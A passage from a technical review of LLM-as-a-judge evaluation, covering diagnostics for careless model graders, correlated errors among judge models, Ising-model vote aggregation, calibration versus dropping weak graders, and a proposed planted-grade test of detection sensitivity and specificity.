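### Which diagnostics would expose an indifferent grader

As an additional check, Cong and colleagues excluded graders whose fit statistics were below 0.5 or above 1.5. These statistics divide a grader's average squared residual by the variance the statistical model predicts, so a typical grader gets about 1. This screen would catch a language model that scores at random but might miss one that gives a default score.

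Suppose the expected scores for a batch of outputs average 3 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and honest errors have a standard deviation of 1. A grader that always gives 3 has a fit statistic of 0.8², or 0.64, and passes. Uniformly random scores have a variance of 2, so the statistic is 2 + 0.64 = 2.64 and the grader fails. The other diagnostics from the audits would give these results:

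| Diagnostic | Random scores | Always a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity | Normal | Normal |
| Agreement between runs | Low | Perfect |
| Fit statistic | 2.64, fails | 0.64, passes |
| Correlation with trusted scores | About zero | Impossible to calculate |
| Change in severity with quality | As large as the change in quality | As large as the change in quality |

The last two rows are the most informative because they directly measure whether the scores vary with quality. They need trusted scores, or at least scores from other graders that vary with quality. Reversing the order of the questions is useful when a model fills in a whole form, since a model that answers by position would give the same sequence of answers in either order.

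Repeatability can be misleading. Sunkavalli's measure compares how much a model's scores vary between runs with how much they vary between essays, so a model that gave every essay the same score would get a perfect result.

### When graders share their mistakes

Evaluators often combine verdicts from several models, hoping the models' errors will cancel out. This works best when the verdicts are conditionally independent given the correct answer. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) argue in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that language models often violate this condition because they share training data, architectures, prompts and failure modes. Two versions of the same model may overlook the same false citation, so the second verdict adds little information to the first.

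Suppose three graders mark items yes or no, and half the items deserve a yes. Each grader is equally accurate on both kinds of item. Two of the graders are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time, and they always agree. The third is an independent model that is right 90% of the time. It agrees with the copies when all three are right (0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of items) and when all three are wrong (0.4 × 0.1 = 4%).

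| Grader | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy | 60% | 100% |
| Independent model | 90% | 58% |

If two graders' errors were independent, they could agree on every item only by always being right or always being wrong. A latent-class model that assumes independence therefore rates the two graders that always agree as perfect and the good grader as barely better than a coin toss. Its labels are right 60% of the time, although the good grader is right 90% of the time. The estimates fit the votes exactly, so grading more items won't correct them, and the analyst can't detect the error from the fit.

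A few gold items would usually show that the independent model is more accurate than the copies. On 20 of them, it would outscore the copies about 98% of the time. But even if the analyst knows each grader's exact accuracy, the copies can still outweigh the independent model if the analyst counts every vote as separate evidence. The independent model's vote multiplies the odds of an answer by 9, and each copy's vote multiplies them by 1.5. Two copies together multiply the odds by only 2.25, but six multiply them by 11.4, which is enough to outweigh the independent model.

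### Modelling the dependence

Balasubramanian and colleagues represent the dependence with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnetic particles influence each other. If vⱼ is 1 when grader j votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the probability of a set of votes for an item with true label y is proportional to

exp[Σⱼ hⱼ(y) vⱼ + Σ_(j<k) Wⱼₖ(y) vⱼvₖ]

hⱼ describes grader j's own tendency to vote yes. A positive Wⱼₖ means that graders j and k vote yes together more often than their separate tendencies would suggest. If W is the same for both true labels, a weighted vote is still the best way to combine the votes, but with weights that account for the overlap. If W differs between the labels, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the true label. W could differ if, for instance, several models make the same mistake only on toxic comments.

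The researchers tested this with six models on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is correct. Only the last included machine-made text. They fitted the models without using the known labels, then measured accuracy against those labels:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same W | Ising, separate W |
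|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxic comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Correct summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These results used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task. The method also needs enough graders. It couldn't have worked in the example with three graders, because three yes-or-no votes have only eight possible patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The simpler Ising model has ten unknowns and the fuller one has 13. Six graders give 63 numbers for 28 or 43 unknowns, although that alone doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

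### Keeping or dropping weak graders

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, finds that using items with known answers to identify and drop the weakest graders often makes a panel's probabilities worse. The study used four benchmarks in which graders, including reward models, pick the better of two answers. Li used half of the labelled pairs to estimate each grader's accuracy, weight its votes, and calibrate the combined probabilities, so that answers given a 70% chance of being better would be better about 70% of the time.

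The other half was the test set. The error in the table is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better probabilities and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

| Benchmark | Graders available | Error, five most accurate graders | Error, all graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

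A weak grader can help because its disagreement marks an item as uncertain. If graders' errors are independent and their accuracies are known, a grader that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the analyst can reverse its votes. Keeping the weak graders still helped after Li removed near-duplicates from the same model families. Without calibration, however, dropping them sometimes improved accuracy.

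A model that ignores the answers and always picks the first one is right about half the time if their order is random, so this method gives it almost no weight, even if the evaluator hasn't diagnosed the carelessness. The method works less well if a model ignores content only on long outputs, because its single weight will be too low for short outputs and too high for long ones. Calibration also requires known answers, which are scarce for the subjective judgments that many evaluations collect.

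### Testing detection with planted grades

None of these six studies sorts model graders, or their individual grades, into attentive and careless classes, so none provides a sensitivity or specificity for detecting careless grades from language models. The test proposed below would measure both.

The evaluator secretly gives some graders the wrong material and records their grades under the original output. The detection method receives only the grades. The evaluator knows which grades are unrelated to the output, so they can measure the method's sensitivity as the share of those grades it flags.

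| What the model receives | What the planted grade imitates |
|---|---|
| A different answer to the same question | A grade unrelated to the output |
| The question with no answer | A grade based on the question alone |
| The first half of the answer | A grade that ignores the end of a long output |

If a test simulates careless grading by giving the model a different answer to grade, that answer should respond to the same question, because an off-topic text would receive an obviously low score. The resulting grades have a typical average and spread, so a method can detect them only by comparing them with the quality of the output the model was supposed to grade. When the answer is missing, some models point this out or give a zero. The evaluator should count these replies separately, because they would make careless grading look too easy to detect.

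Specificity is harder to measure, because a grader can be careless even when it received the right output. The evaluator could damage some outputs, for example by reversing their main conclusions, and check that the grader's score falls. Judgments that pass this check are a reasonable sample of attentive ones, though a grader that notices severe damage may still miss smaller errors.

The test should include graders that always receive the wrong output as well as graders that receive it only occasionally. Suppose that quality and honest errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and that the method is given the expected score for every output. Grades based on a different, randomly chosen output then have residuals with a standard deviation of 1.73. If 10% of grades are careless and the method flags every grade with a probability of carelessness above 0.5, it detects only 10% of the careless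 grades, with a specificity of 99.6%. If instead 10% of graders are careless on every output, and every grader has graded 20 outputs, it detects 87% of the careless graders, with a specificity of 99.4%. Real figures would be lower, because the method would have to estimate the expected scores.

The margin of error on a sensitivity near 50% is about 10 percentage points with 100 planted grades and about 5 with 400. These margins assume that the planted grades are independent, so the evaluator should spread them over many outputs and graders instead of repeating a few. To test how the method handles graders that share mistakes, the evaluator could also give two related models the same wrong answer. Their grades would agree but have nothing to do with the output, and a method that assumes graders make errors independently might rate them as the best on the panel.
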